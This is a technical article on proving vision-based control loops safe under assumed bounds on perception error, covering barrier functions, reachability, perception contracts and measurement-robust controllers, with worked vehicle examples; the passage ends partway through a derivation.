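# Closed-Loop Verification Under Assumed Bounds on Perception Error

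## What a safety proof under bounded perception error says

Closed-loop verification means proving mathematically that a machine and its controller, running together, stay out of a set of dangerous states. The loop is "closed" because sensors measure the world, software uses the measurements to pick an action, and the action changes what the sensors measure next. When one of the sensors is a camera, the proof usually assumes that the perception system, which turns images into quantities such as distance and position, is never wrong by more than a stated amount. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) lists lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight among the problems to which researchers have applied such proofs.

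The condition is there because nobody knows how to write a formal specification for the camera software itself.

### Why the camera software has no specification

The specification of a sorting routine is that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order, and a verifier can check the program against it for every possible list. It is harder to specify a module that should report a pedestrian at 10 metres whenever the image shows one, because somebody has to define the set of images that show a pedestrian at 10 metres, in every weather and from every camera angle. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, point out that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, that few of these grids make sense, and that no one can describe which ones. An error-free procedure for reading the pedestrian's position off the pixels would define the set, but anyone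 who had one would already have solved the problem that the module is supposed to solve.

Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help much. If a pedestrian is defined as a thing with a head, a torso, arms and legs, then each of those parts needs a definition in pixels too. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes this as a grounding problem, in which one unspecifiable concept rests on four others. People have the same difficulty specifying their own vision. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example that a physicist can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their mother.

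The obstacle to a safety proof is raw sensor input rather than neural networks as such. Girard-Satabin and colleagues contrast the camera case with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are already meaningful numbers, such as the position of an intruding aircraft, and researchers have formally proved safety properties of a neural-network version.

### Splitting the loop

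Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to change the problem: leave the learned component unspecified and specify the whole system. "The vehicle keeps a minimum distance from any object" is a statement about metres, and it mentions no pixels. To prove it, engineers cut the loop into four parts:

- the plant, meaning the physical machine, whose state x changes under the control action u: ẋ = f(x, u)
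- the sensor, which produces an image y from the state and from conditions w such as lighting and weather: y = p(x, w)
- the estimator, usually a neural network, which turns the image into an estimate of the state: x̂ = q(y)
- the controller, which acts on the estimate: u = k(x̂)

The state is whatever physical quantities the safety claim is about. Engineers know f and k well enough to reason about them. They have no usable formula for p, and q is hard to analyse on images that nobody can describe. So the standard move replaces the middle two parts with a single line:

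x̂ = x + e, with |e| ≤ ε

The perception error e includes the effects of the camera, the network and the weather. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that the safety argument then needs only a bound on the error and no model of the camera. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) add in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the additive form loses no generality, because one can always choose ε large enough to contain every error that occurs, although this makes the result more cautious. That is true almost by definition, since e is the difference between the estimate and the truth. How much the assumption claims therefore depends entirely on the choice of ε.

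The error bound can vary with the system's state. For example, Geng and colleagues note that images may blur at high speed. Missed detections are harder to describe with a bound. In one of the simulated bad-weather scenes of Miao and colleagues, the detector missed the vehicle ahead altogether, so there was no estimate whose error could be measured in metres. A proof about bounded error covers such a case only if somebody has decided how the controller should treat a missing estimate.

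### A worked example, with the definitions

A vehicle drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance d in metres, and the controller sets the speed v directly, so ḋ = −v. The vehicle must keep d at 2 m or more.

The safe set C contains the states that count as safe. It is usually defined by a function h that is non-negative on exactly those states: C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. Here h(d) = d − 2.

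A set C is invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves, meaning that x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0. Invariance depends on the controller, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls a set "controlled invariant" if at least one controller can make it invariant. Many sensible-looking sets are not controlled invariant, such as the set of all states outside the forbidden zone for a real car. At 20 m/s and a distance of 2.1 m, the car is still outside the zone, but no brake can keep it there. Unlike a real car, the vehicle in the example can change speed instantly, which keeps the arithmetic short.

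A control barrier function (CBF) turns invariance into a condition on each single action. In the form that Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, have their controller enforce, the condition is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The function h qualifies as a CBF if every safe state leaves some action that satisfies the condition. With α(h) = 0.5h the example gives −v ≥ −0.5(d − 2), or

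v ≤ 0.5(d − 2)

The limit is 4 m/s at 10 m, 1 m/s at 4 m and zero at 2 m.

A safety filter sits between an ordinary controller and the plant. It replaces the controller's proposed action u₀ with the u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the CBF condition, so it changes u₀ only as much as the condition requires. At a distance of 10 m, for example, the filter reduces a cruise control command of 6 m/s to 4 m/s but leaves a command of 3 m/s unchanged.

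So far the controller has known d exactly. Now suppose it has only a camera's estimate d̂, with the assumption that |d̂ − d| ≤ 1 m. If the controller treats the estimate as the truth and the camera reads 1 m too long, the vehicle drives at 0.5(d − 1), crosses the 2 m line at 0.5 m/s, and continues slowly towards 1 m.

The repair is to consider every true state compatible with the estimate. This state-estimate set is {x : |x̂ − x| ≤ ε}, which for d̂ = 10 runs from 9 m to 11 m. The speed has to be acceptable for all of them, and the closest is the demanding one, so d̂ − 1 takes the place of d:

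v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 3), with v never negative

At d̂ = 10 the limit falls from 4 to 3.5 m/s. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, interpret this sort of tightening as inflating the obstacle, and here its 2 m zone has indeed grown to 3 m. (Measurement-robust CBFs, the subject of the paper by Dean and colleagues, build a comparable margin into the condition for more complicated machines.)

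The bound on perception error gives d̂ ≤ d + 1. Substituting this into the rule gives v ≤ 0.5(d − 2) at every safe distance, which is the original condition on the true state. The margin d − 2 therefore shrinks by at most half its current size per second, so d(t) − 2 ≥ (d(0) − 2)e^(−t/2), which never goes below zero. A vehicle that always drives at the limit comes to rest as d̂ reaches 3 m. The true distance is then between 2 m, if the camera overestimates by 1 m, and 4 m, if it underestimates by 1 m.

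The argument used only one side of the bound, the limit on overestimates of distance. An overestimate lets the vehicle get closer than the estimate indicates, whereas an underestimate makes it stop early, which is a nuisance. Published bounds are still often symmetric, because in more than one dimension it is rarely so clear which direction of error is dangerous.

Reachability analysis gets to a similar conclusion without a barrier function. It computes, step by step, a reachable set that contains every state the system can arrive at. If F gives the state one time step later, each set has to satisfy

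X_{k+1} ⊇ {F(x, k(x + e)) : x ∈ X_k, |e| ≤ ε}

and the system is safe over the horizon if none of the sets touches an unsafe state. Start the vehicle at exactly 10 m, drive at the limit and take steps of 0.1 s. The estimate lies between 9 and 11 m, the speed between 3 and 4 m/s, and the next distance between 9.6 and 9.7 m. One step later the range is 9.22 to 9.415 m. The interval slides towards the obstacle, widens, and settles between 2 and 4 m. For realistic systems nobody can compute these sets exactly, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, note the drawback, which is that each step starts from the previous step's approximation and the excess accumulates.

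### The guarantee is conditional

Both methods prove a statement with an "if" in it: if the error stays within 1 m, the vehicle stays at least 2 m away. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the general pattern, which in simplified notation is

Ĝ ∧ A ⇒ G

Ĝ is a property proved about the model, A is the assumption that ties the model to a particular machine in a particular environment, and G is the property of the real machine. If A is false, Ĝ is still a correct theorem, but nothing follows about the vehicle. If the camera reads 1.5 m too long, the vehicle in the example creeps towards a distance of 1.5 m, even though the proof contains no mistake.

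The example also assumes that the obstacle stands still, that speed commands take effect at once, and that the vehicle starts at 2 m or more. Li and colleagues require that any assumption be possible to satisfy and possible to refute. The 1 m bound passes, since a single tape measurement could refute it. Confirming the bound is harder because it covers every image the camera will ever take in service, and nobody could describe those images in the first place. It is therefore unclear whether assuming the bound removes the difficulty of describing the images or only moves it to the task of confirming the bound.

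Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They found that authors often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely state their assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

### Three kinds of bound

"The error is at most 1 m" is ambiguous, and the conclusion about the vehicle changes with the reading.

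The strictest assumption is a worst-case bound, which requires |e(t)| ≤ ε at every moment of every run. Lin and colleagues use this kind of bound and ask whether the system stays safe up to a finite time for every error signal the bound allows, including one designed by an adversary. This supports a strong conclusion, that the vehicle never comes closer than 2 m, but the bound is hard to justify. Geng and colleagues warn that a worst-case bound may need strong assumptions, and criticise earlier reachability work on vision-based controllers for relying on a hand-chosen noise bound.

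A probabilistic bound per run is weaker. It requires P(|e_k| ≤ ε at all sampling times k) ≥ 1 − δ, where the designer picks the failure probability δ. Jahanshahi and Chen prove a bound of this form and cover the time between samples with a separate assumption about how fast the error can grow. With δ = 0.05, the vehicle keeps its distance in at least 95% of runs. The bound must hold over the whole run, which is a much stronger requirement than holding with probability 95% at each frame. For a run of 100 frames, the simplest way to get this from per-frame bounds is to allow a miss probability of only 0.05% at each frame. As *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for bounds from calibration data, the guarantee holds on average over runs and not for an individual one. If fog is rare, the vehicle could fail in most foggy runs and still meet the 95% guarantee.

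The weakest kind limits the fraction of time steps at which the error exceeds its bound:

(1/T) Σ 1[|e_t| > ε_t] ≤ δ + c/T

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the bound fails and 0 otherwise, the bound ε_t may adapt during the run, and the term c/T approaches zero as the number of steps T grows. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, prove such a guarantee for a learned estimate of how safe an action is, and they call it a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard one. *When World Models Lie* (2026) combines the last two kinds: with high probability over runs, the fraction of steps with an oversized prediction error stays below a limit. Such an average doesn't imply that any given run is safe. At ten estimates per second, a 1% miss rate allows 360 bad estimates in an hour. These might do no harm if spread evenly, but if they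 are consecutive, the vehicle drives on wrong distances for 36 seconds, possibly right in front of the obstacle.

### The same gap in guaranteed-safe AI

Some proposals would extend proofs of this form to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof is therefore conditional on the world model, just as the proof in the vehicle example is conditional on its assumed error bound. One type of specification in the paper uses neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states, which raises the pedestrian problem again. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of the Python testing library Hypothesis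 objected that this approach moves the problem elsewhere, since somebody must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how doubt about the model affects the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37%. The reply seems fair, but someone still has to find p, just as someone has to find ε for the camera.

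### The order of the work

With the claim stated, the remaining tasks run roughly in this order:

1. Work out how much error the loop can tolerate, and write it down as a perception contract, which lists for each true state the outputs the perception system may give.
2. Design a controller that stays safe for every state the bound allows.
3. Establish the bound for the real perception system, from labelled samples, with conformal prediction, or by modelling the sensor.
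4. Where the controller is already fixed, compute where it can go under the bound.
5. Measure what a wide bound costs in speed or in tasks the machine can no longer do.
6. Look for ways the bound fails, through conditions unlike the calibration data or through deliberate attack.
7. Judge whether the evidence supports the bound well enough to rely on the proof.

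## Writing a perception contract and proving the loop safe from it

A perception contract specifies which outputs the perception system may give in each true state of the machine without putting safety at risk. Engineers derive it from what the controller can tolerate, so it describes how accurate the perception system has to be, which may differ a lot from how accurate it is.

### The definition, and why it implies safety

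Let h(x, e) be the estimate that the camera and the network together produce when the machine is in state x and the environment is e, where e collects conditions such as light and fog. (These are the usual letters in work on contracts. Here h is not a barrier function and e is not an error.) The controller k turns an estimate z into an action, and F gives the state one time step later. R is a set of safe states that is invariant under perfect perception, and E′ is the set of environments that the claim covers. In the form that Miao and colleagues use, a perception contract is a map M from each state x to a set M(x) of outputs that meets two conditions:

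- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x ∈ R and every e ∈ E′
- Correctness: F(x, k(z)) ∈ R for every x ∈ R and every z ∈ M(x)

Safety follows by induction. Suppose the machine is in R at time t. By conformance, the perception output lies in M(x_t). By correctness, the controller's response to any output in M(x_t) leads to a state in R. A machine that starts in R therefore stays in R, which contains only safe states. The argument does not require e to stay constant, so fog may form or clear during the run as long as every condition that occurs belongs to E′.

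A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder. If M(x) contains every possible output, any camera conforms, but hardly any controller is correct. No real camera conforms when M(x) contains only the true value, and proving correctness is then the same as in the old proof, which assumes perfect perception.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use a variant that requires conformance on a region containing every state the real system can reach. This seems circular, because the reachable states depend on the perception system that the contract is meant to help verify. They reply that a very crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough. Another way to avoid the circularity is to compute the reachable sets with M in place of the camera. If those sets stay inside the region, induction on time steps shows that the real system does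 too, so its reachable states need not be known beforehand.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only F, k and M, for which they have formulas or code. They can only test conformance, which involves h. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, attribute this to the lack of a specification for images. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write that the problem of verifying the network has "shifted" to proving that M encloses its outputs, and they give only statistical evidence that it does.

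So a contract doesn't close the gap between images and specifications, but it does give testers a pass or fail for each labelled image, which they lacked before. Checking each image can reveal more than watching whether the vehicle stays safe. In one simulated scene from Astorga and colleagues, a car in the rightmost of three lanes was drifting towards the middle lane. The network detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the controller did not steer back. The error did no harm at low speed, and a monitor that checked only the car's behaviour would have accepted it. But the output violated the contract, because it would have broken the invariant at a higher speed.

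### The contract in the running example

For the vehicle that approaches an obstacle, R is the set of distances d ≥ 2 m. The controller drives at 0.5(d̂ − 3) m/s, or stands still if that is negative. A suitable contract is

M(d) = {d̂ : d̂ ≤ d + 1}

The same substitution as before proves correctness. If a new estimate arrives every 0.1 s, the margin d − 2 shrinks by at most 5% per step and never becomes negative.

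The contract sets no lower limit on the reported distance, so it is weaker than the accuracy requirement |d̂ − d| ≤ 1. A detector that reports 0 m for every image satisfies the contract, but the vehicle never moves, so someone has to check separately that the detector is useful. The contract also covers missed obstacles if the software reports them as an infinite distance, which the contract forbids in every state.

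Even this contract is stricter than invariance requires. Solving d − 0.05(d̂ − 3) ≥ 2 for d̂ gives the most permissive contract for this controller:

d̂ ≤ 20d − 37

The largest permitted reading is still 3 m when the vehicle is 2 m from the obstacle, as before, but it rises to 23 m when the vehicle is 3 m away. Given that reading, the vehicle would set off at 10 m/s, cover 1 m in 0.1 s, and stop on the line when the next estimate arrived. No real car can stop instantly, but real systems also tolerate larger errors further from the edge of R. Astorga and colleagues note that a lane-keeping car can bear more error when it is in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead. They add that the most permissive contract for a realistic system may be too complicated to write down in any manageable logic, so they look for a simpler contract contained within it.

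### Building a contract from a proof and a set of images

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, developed the 2021 method further. Their construction has five steps:

1. Prove the controller safe with perfect perception. For lane keeping, the proof uses a tracking error that combines the distance from the lane centre with the heading angle, and shows that it never grows.
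2. Divide the states into cells. In each cell, fit a linear relation between the true values and the network's outputs by regression. The fitted values capture the network's systematic bias and become the centres of the sets M(x).
3. Search the whole cell for the output nearest to its centre that would make the tracking error grow. An optimisation solver does this, and the radius of the sets is slightly less than the distance it finds.
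4. Put M in place of the camera in the C code of the controller and the vehicle model, and check the result with the program analyser CBMC. This catches differences between the mathematics and the code, such as an arctangent that programmers compute in another way to avoid dividing by zero.
5. Run the real network on test images and count how many outputs fall inside M(x).

The images determine only the centre of each set. The safety requirement sets the radius, so correctness holds by construction, while the conformance rate is measured on the test images.

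The lane-keeping study simulated a Polaris electric vehicle in a lane 4 m wide, with LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, as the perception system. The images covered two-, four- and six-lane roads by day and at dawn. With at least 300 test images per cell, Hoeffding's inequality gives 90% confidence that the true conformance rate is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured rate. In the finest of three grids, with 160 cells, several cells reached rates above 90%. Using finer grids and testing only on two-lane roads each raised the rates.

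The rates were close to zero in the middle of the lane, where the vehicle is safest, because the invariant required that the tracking error never grow. If a vehicle is 1 cm left of centre and the camera places it 1 cm right of centre, the controller steers left and the error grows slightly. This is harmless, but it breaks the invariant, so the contract had to forbid almost every output there. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the rates in the middle were no longer low. They remained low for vehicles near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, which is a dangerous state.

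They repeated the work on a farm robot that drives between crop rows 76 cm apart, using images from three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. The robot must not hit the plants, and it must not turn more than 30° from the row, because the network's output becomes very inaccurate beyond that angle. The pattern of high and low rates was nearly the same.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading a 90% conformance rate as a 90% chance of staying safe, because they sampled states and conditions uniformly and a vehicle on the road does not encounter them uniformly. The induction also requires every output in a run to conform. A 3 s run at their time step of 0.1 s has 30 outputs. If each conformed with probability 90%, independently of the others, all 30 would conform in only about 4% of runs.

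### Learning the contract from counterexamples

Balls around a regression line describe the set of tolerable errors only crudely. Astorga and colleagues replaced them with logical formulas, which a program finds by trial and correction. The program's learner proposes a decision tree that accepts every recorded pair of true and estimated values known to preserve the invariant. Its teacher then uses a constraint solver to check whether the tree also accepts a pair that would break the invariant. If it does, the learner adds that pair to its list of forbidden pairs and proposes a new tree. The search ends when the solver finds no such pair.

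One contract from the lane-keeping study covers a car between 0.6 and 1.2 m left of the centre line and turned slightly towards it. If the distance error (in metres) and the heading error (in radians) add up to less than 0.163, the contract further requires only that the heading error be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6°. Neither condition has a lower limit, so this contract is one-sided, like the one in the running example. Larger errors are acceptable under a more complicated condition. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such formulas by hand, and this example supports their doubt.

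The study used 24,144 images of roads and 7,733 of crop rows, and divided the lane-keeping states into 40 regions. In 30 of them, every recorded estimate preserved a relaxed invariant, which lets the tracking error grow while it is still small. The program found a contract for all 40 regions when the car could travel at any speed between 2.5 and 3 m/s. This took about 5 minutes on average for the 30 safe regions. The program also found contracts for all 25 of the farm robot's regions.

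In the other 10 lane-keeping regions, some of the network's outputs broke the invariant. No correct contract could include those outputs, so the network doesn't conform there. When the car was at the edge of the road and the camera faced away from the lane centre, the network often failed and the controller drove the car off the road.

Astorga and colleagues then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 s each. At a constant 2.8 m/s, the contracts correctly classified 99.9% of the estimates as harmless or harmful in the safe regions and 88.6% in the unsafe ones. These figures measure classification accuracy rather than conformance, since a harmful estimate that the contract rejects counts as a success. They support using a contract as an alarm wherever a second, more accurate sensor supplies the true state.

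The proof of correctness also has a small gap. The solver works with approximations, and it sometimes returned spurious counterexamples, which the contract already excluded. If it found only these, the program accepted the contract. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that they have not strictly proved the contract correct in those cases.

An earlier method, from *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019), uses counterexamples to change the controller too. It first designs a controller assuming perfect perception. A search program then looks for simulated situations in which the real perception software leads to a violation. The method uses those failures to fit a simple model of the perception errors, designs a controller that tolerates those errors, and repeats the search.

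In the braking study, a car had to stop for traffic cones without being hit by the car behind. The first controller acted on distance estimates of up to 25 m. The search found cases in which the cones were much further away than estimated, so the car braked hard and the one behind ran into it. The dangerous errors here were underestimates, which are harmless in the running example. Later failures involved a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the cones. After 40 counterexamples, the method produced a controller that acts only on estimates below 16.5 m and otherwise slows to 7.6 m/s. In a lane-keeping study, it needed only 11 failed runs to produce a controller that relies mostly on the compass heading and less on the camera.

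The search found no further failures in either case. This is weaker than a proof of correctness, as Ghosh and colleagues say, because a search can miss failures. Their error model also assumes zero error wherever no counterexample has been found, so it doesn't enclose the real perception system's outputs even approximately. The method is good at finding which errors matter, and a contract could start from those.

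### Searching for the contract and the operating domain together

All these methods fix the set of environments in advance. If the camera performs badly in some of them, a contract that covers the camera's outputs becomes too wide for the correctness proof, and the attempt fails. *Refining Perception Contracts* treats the environments as something to solve for. Its algorithm works backwards compared with that of Hsieh and colleagues, in that it fits the size of the sets M(x) to the data and then checks whether the result is safe:

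1. Sample states and environments, run the perception system, and fit a centre and a radius for M(x) so that a chosen share of the outputs falls inside.
2. Compute the reachable sets of the machine with M in place of the camera.
3. If they stay within the requirement, stop and return the contract with the current set of environments.
4. If they lie entirely outside the requirement at some moment, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
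5. If they are partly outside, split the starting states, remove environments in which the estimates are poor, and go back to the first step.

The set of environments shrinks towards a nominal one in which the machine is known to work. The algorithm always ends with a contract or a counterexample under some assumptions, mainly that the contract tightens around the camera's actual outputs as the set shrinks.

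Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated aircraft. In the landing case, a small plane flies down a 3° slope from 2.3 km out and must stay within a series of progressively smaller boxes. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the plane's position. In the racing case, a drone flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic copy of a laboratory. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which compares camera images with a model of the room.

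| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, sun angle | fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the fitted samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights within the final environments that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Flights outside them that violated it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

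The theorem requires 100% conformance, and neither system comes near it. As a result, one of the 30 landing flights left the reachable set that the proof had computed for it, though it stayed inside the required boxes. The other flights were safe too, probably because the requirement left some slack and most bad estimates were brief. But the theorem doesn't explain their safety, so the evidence for it is the flights themselves, and there were few of them. Thirty flights without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, and 20 flights without a violation are compatible with a rate of nearly 14%.

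The rates also depend heavily on where the samples come from. The drone's contract held for 72% of the samples used to fit it and for 94% of the outputs along actual flights, so a conformance rate means little without its sampling distribution. The stated confidence in these rates is slightly too high, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, and the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With 40,000 samples and a simple contract the difference is probably small, and a separate test set would remove it.

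Elsewhere, nonconformance did coincide with failure. Miao and colleagues, who run contracts in reverse during operation to correct estimates, could not rescue 12 of 45 unsafe driving scenarios, and they suspect violations of conformance. (Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn such a reverse map directly.)

Staying inside a safe set is not always enough. A landing aircraft has to converge on its approach path, and an invariant alone would let it wander anywhere within the permitted region. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, therefore strengthen the correctness condition. They use a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from where it should be, and require it to fall at a minimum rate outside a target region, whatever permitted output the controller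 receives:

∇V(x) · f(x, k(z)) ≤ −W(x) for every z ∈ M(x)

W is positive outside the target region. In the target region, the landing aircraft is within 3.6 m of the reference path. The algorithm divides the state space into small cells and computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each. If the bound is zero or positive in any cell outside the target region, the algorithm shrinks the set of environments, fits a new contract and repeats the check. It outputs a contract and an operating design domain (ODD), the range of conditions for which the claim holds.

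This algorithm found contracts and domains for simulator images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow. A theorem in the paper states that whatever the algorithm returns is a valid contract. This is true of the Lyapunov condition, but the fitting step guarantees conformance only at a chosen rate with a chosen confidence, while the definition requires it for every state and environment in the domain. Like the earlier safety results, the stability result therefore depends on conformance in states and environments that were not tested.

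### Does fitting the domain to the contract empty the claim?

Whenever the proof fails, the algorithm discards some of the conditions that made it fail, and it can continue until little more than the nominal environment is left. A proof of safety over so few conditions would not achieve much. The 2023 landing study also covered a narrow range of starting states, with positions confined to a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high. When Li and colleagues lengthened the box and widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 test flights from it violated the requirement.

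The smaller claim is the accurate one. The landing system was unreliable in some kinds of light before anyone ran the algorithm, so a claim about "daylight landings" would have been false. Of the 30 flights outside the final domains, 27 violated the requirement, which suggests that the algorithm was not mostly discarding harmless conditions to make the proof easier. The search also found an effect of sun angle that a designer might not have guessed. At nearly normal brightness, a sun angle between 0.25 and 0.4 radians produced enough glare to hide the runway's key points. In dimmer surroundings, the sun at the same angle supplied light that the camera needed, and the system worked.

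The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, 

provided that two things hold. The result has to travel with its domain, since "proved safe" without the list of conditions is the false claim again. And somebody has to be able to tell, before and during a flight, whether the aircraft is inside the domain. The sun's angle follows from the clock and the runway's direction. Ambient light on a simulator's scale from 0.2 to 1.2 is harder to match to a real evening, and a domain with a hole in the middle leaves little room for misjudging it.

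The domain also covers only the conditions that researchers chose to vary. The 2023 landing study varied two numbers, brightness and sun angle, and Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for fog and rain. Brightness and sun angle don't describe a dirty lens or fresh paint on the runway, so the search can neither include those conditions in the domain nor rule them out.

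## Designing a controller that stays safe for every state the bound allows

A perception contract takes a controller as given and describes which perception errors it can tolerate. Dean and colleagues start from the error bound instead and design a controller to fit it. Their tool, the measurement-robust control barrier function (MR-CBF), adds a margin to the ordinary CBF condition, and the margin grows with the bound. (From here on, h is a barrier function again and e is the perception error.)

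### One action for every possible state

The method applies to machines whose motion depends linearly on the action, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The safety margin h then changes at the rate

ḣ = a(x) + b(x)·u

Here a = ∇h·f is the rate without any control action, and b = ∇h·g measures how strongly, and in which direction, an action changes the margin. With everything on one side, the ordinary CBF condition is

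c(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

As before, the controller has only the estimate x̂, so it needs one action u that satisfies the condition for the whole state-estimate set:

c(x, u) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε

The controller needs a single action that is safe in every state the bound allows, so a different safe action for each state is not enough. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and may be slightly left or right of its centre. The robot should pass on the left in the first case and on the right in the second, but it can't tell which case it is in, so it has to choose one action that is safe in both.

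This condition would guarantee safety, but it is hard to enforce. To test a single action, the controller must find the lowest value of c over the set, and c can have almost any shape. Dean and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to include the condition in a convex optimisation problem, which solvers can handle quickly and reliably.

They avoid the search by limiting how fast c can vary. A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number L such that the function changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states. Let L_a, L_b and L_α be Lipschitz constants of a, b and α(h). The true state lies within ε of the estimate, so moving from one to the other changes a by at most εL_a, α(h) by at most εL_α, and b·u by at most εL_b‖u‖. Therefore

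c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖)

The MR-CBF condition requires the right-hand side to be non-negative:

a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖)

The controller can evaluate every term. The bound ε may depend on the current measurement, and if it is zero, the ordinary condition returns.

The function h is an MR-CBF if, for every estimate that the perception system can produce from a safe state, some action satisfies the condition with a small margin. The theorem is that any locally Lipschitz controller that always picks such an action keeps the machine in the safe set. The proof uses the inequality above, which implies that if the condition holds at the estimate, then c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state, wherever that state lies within the error bound. Safety then follows from the standard CBF theorem.

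### Back to the vehicle and the obstacle

In the running example, h(d) = d − 2 and ḋ = −v. So a is 0 and b is −1 at every distance, which makes L_a and L_b zero. The remaining term, 0.5(d − 2), has L_α = 0.5. With ε = 1 m, the MR-CBF condition becomes

−v + 0.5(d̂ − 2) ≥ 0.5, or v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 3)

This is exactly the rule that came from replacing d with d̂ − 1.

The two approaches differ only when the reading is below 3 m. The earlier rule then stops the vehicle, whereas the MR-CBF condition makes it reverse, at 1 m/s or more if the reading is 1 m. The state-estimate set for that reading runs from 0 to 2 m, and the condition requires an action that is suitable for every distance in that set, even though a vehicle that has been safe so far cannot be closer than 2 m. If the vehicle could not reverse, h would not be an MR-CBF, although standing still would be safe.

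The term with ‖u‖ vanished because the vehicle moves along a line, where "away from the obstacle" is always the same direction. In a plane, that direction depends on position. For a robot that can move in any direction and must stay at least 2 m from the centre of a post, b is a unit vector pointing away from the post. It turns by up to half a radian for each metre the robot moves, so L_b = 0.5. If the robot passes the post sideways and its position estimate is slightly wrong, part of its velocity may be towards the post, and that part grows with the robot's speed.

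The extra margin also applies where the robot doesn't need it. If the robot drives straight at the post from an estimated distance D, the condition limits its speed to (D − 3)/3, or 2.3 m/s at 10 m. Checking every state in the set would allow 3.5 m/s, because a post that is off to one side comes closer more slowly. The Lipschitz constant doesn't account for this, since it is based on the worst direction of error everywhere.

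### Why the filter can run in real time

The safety filter again picks the action u closest to the proposed action u₀, now subject to the MR-CBF condition. With an ordinary CBF, the condition is linear in u, so the permitted actions lie on one side of a flat boundary and the problem is a quadratic program. The norm ‖u‖ curves the boundary. The condition now has the form

b·u + constant ≥ εL_b‖u‖

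The points (t, w) with t ≥ ‖w‖ form a second-order cone, and the condition requires a linear function of u to lie inside it. Rewriting the quadratic objective with a cone and one extra variable gives a second-order cone program. The permitted actions still form a convex set, because the condition subtracts a norm from a linear function. A solver therefore cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

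### The tolerable error, as a specification for the camera

Does a suitable action exist? The best direction to act in is that of b(x̂). Each unit of action in that direction adds ‖b(x̂)‖ to the left side of the MR-CBF condition and εL_b to the right. If ‖b(x̂)‖ is larger, a strong enough action always works. If it isn't, acting doesn't help, and the condition has to hold with no action at all. So an action exists exactly when

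ε < max{ ‖b(x̂)‖ / L_b , (a(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (L_a + L_α) }

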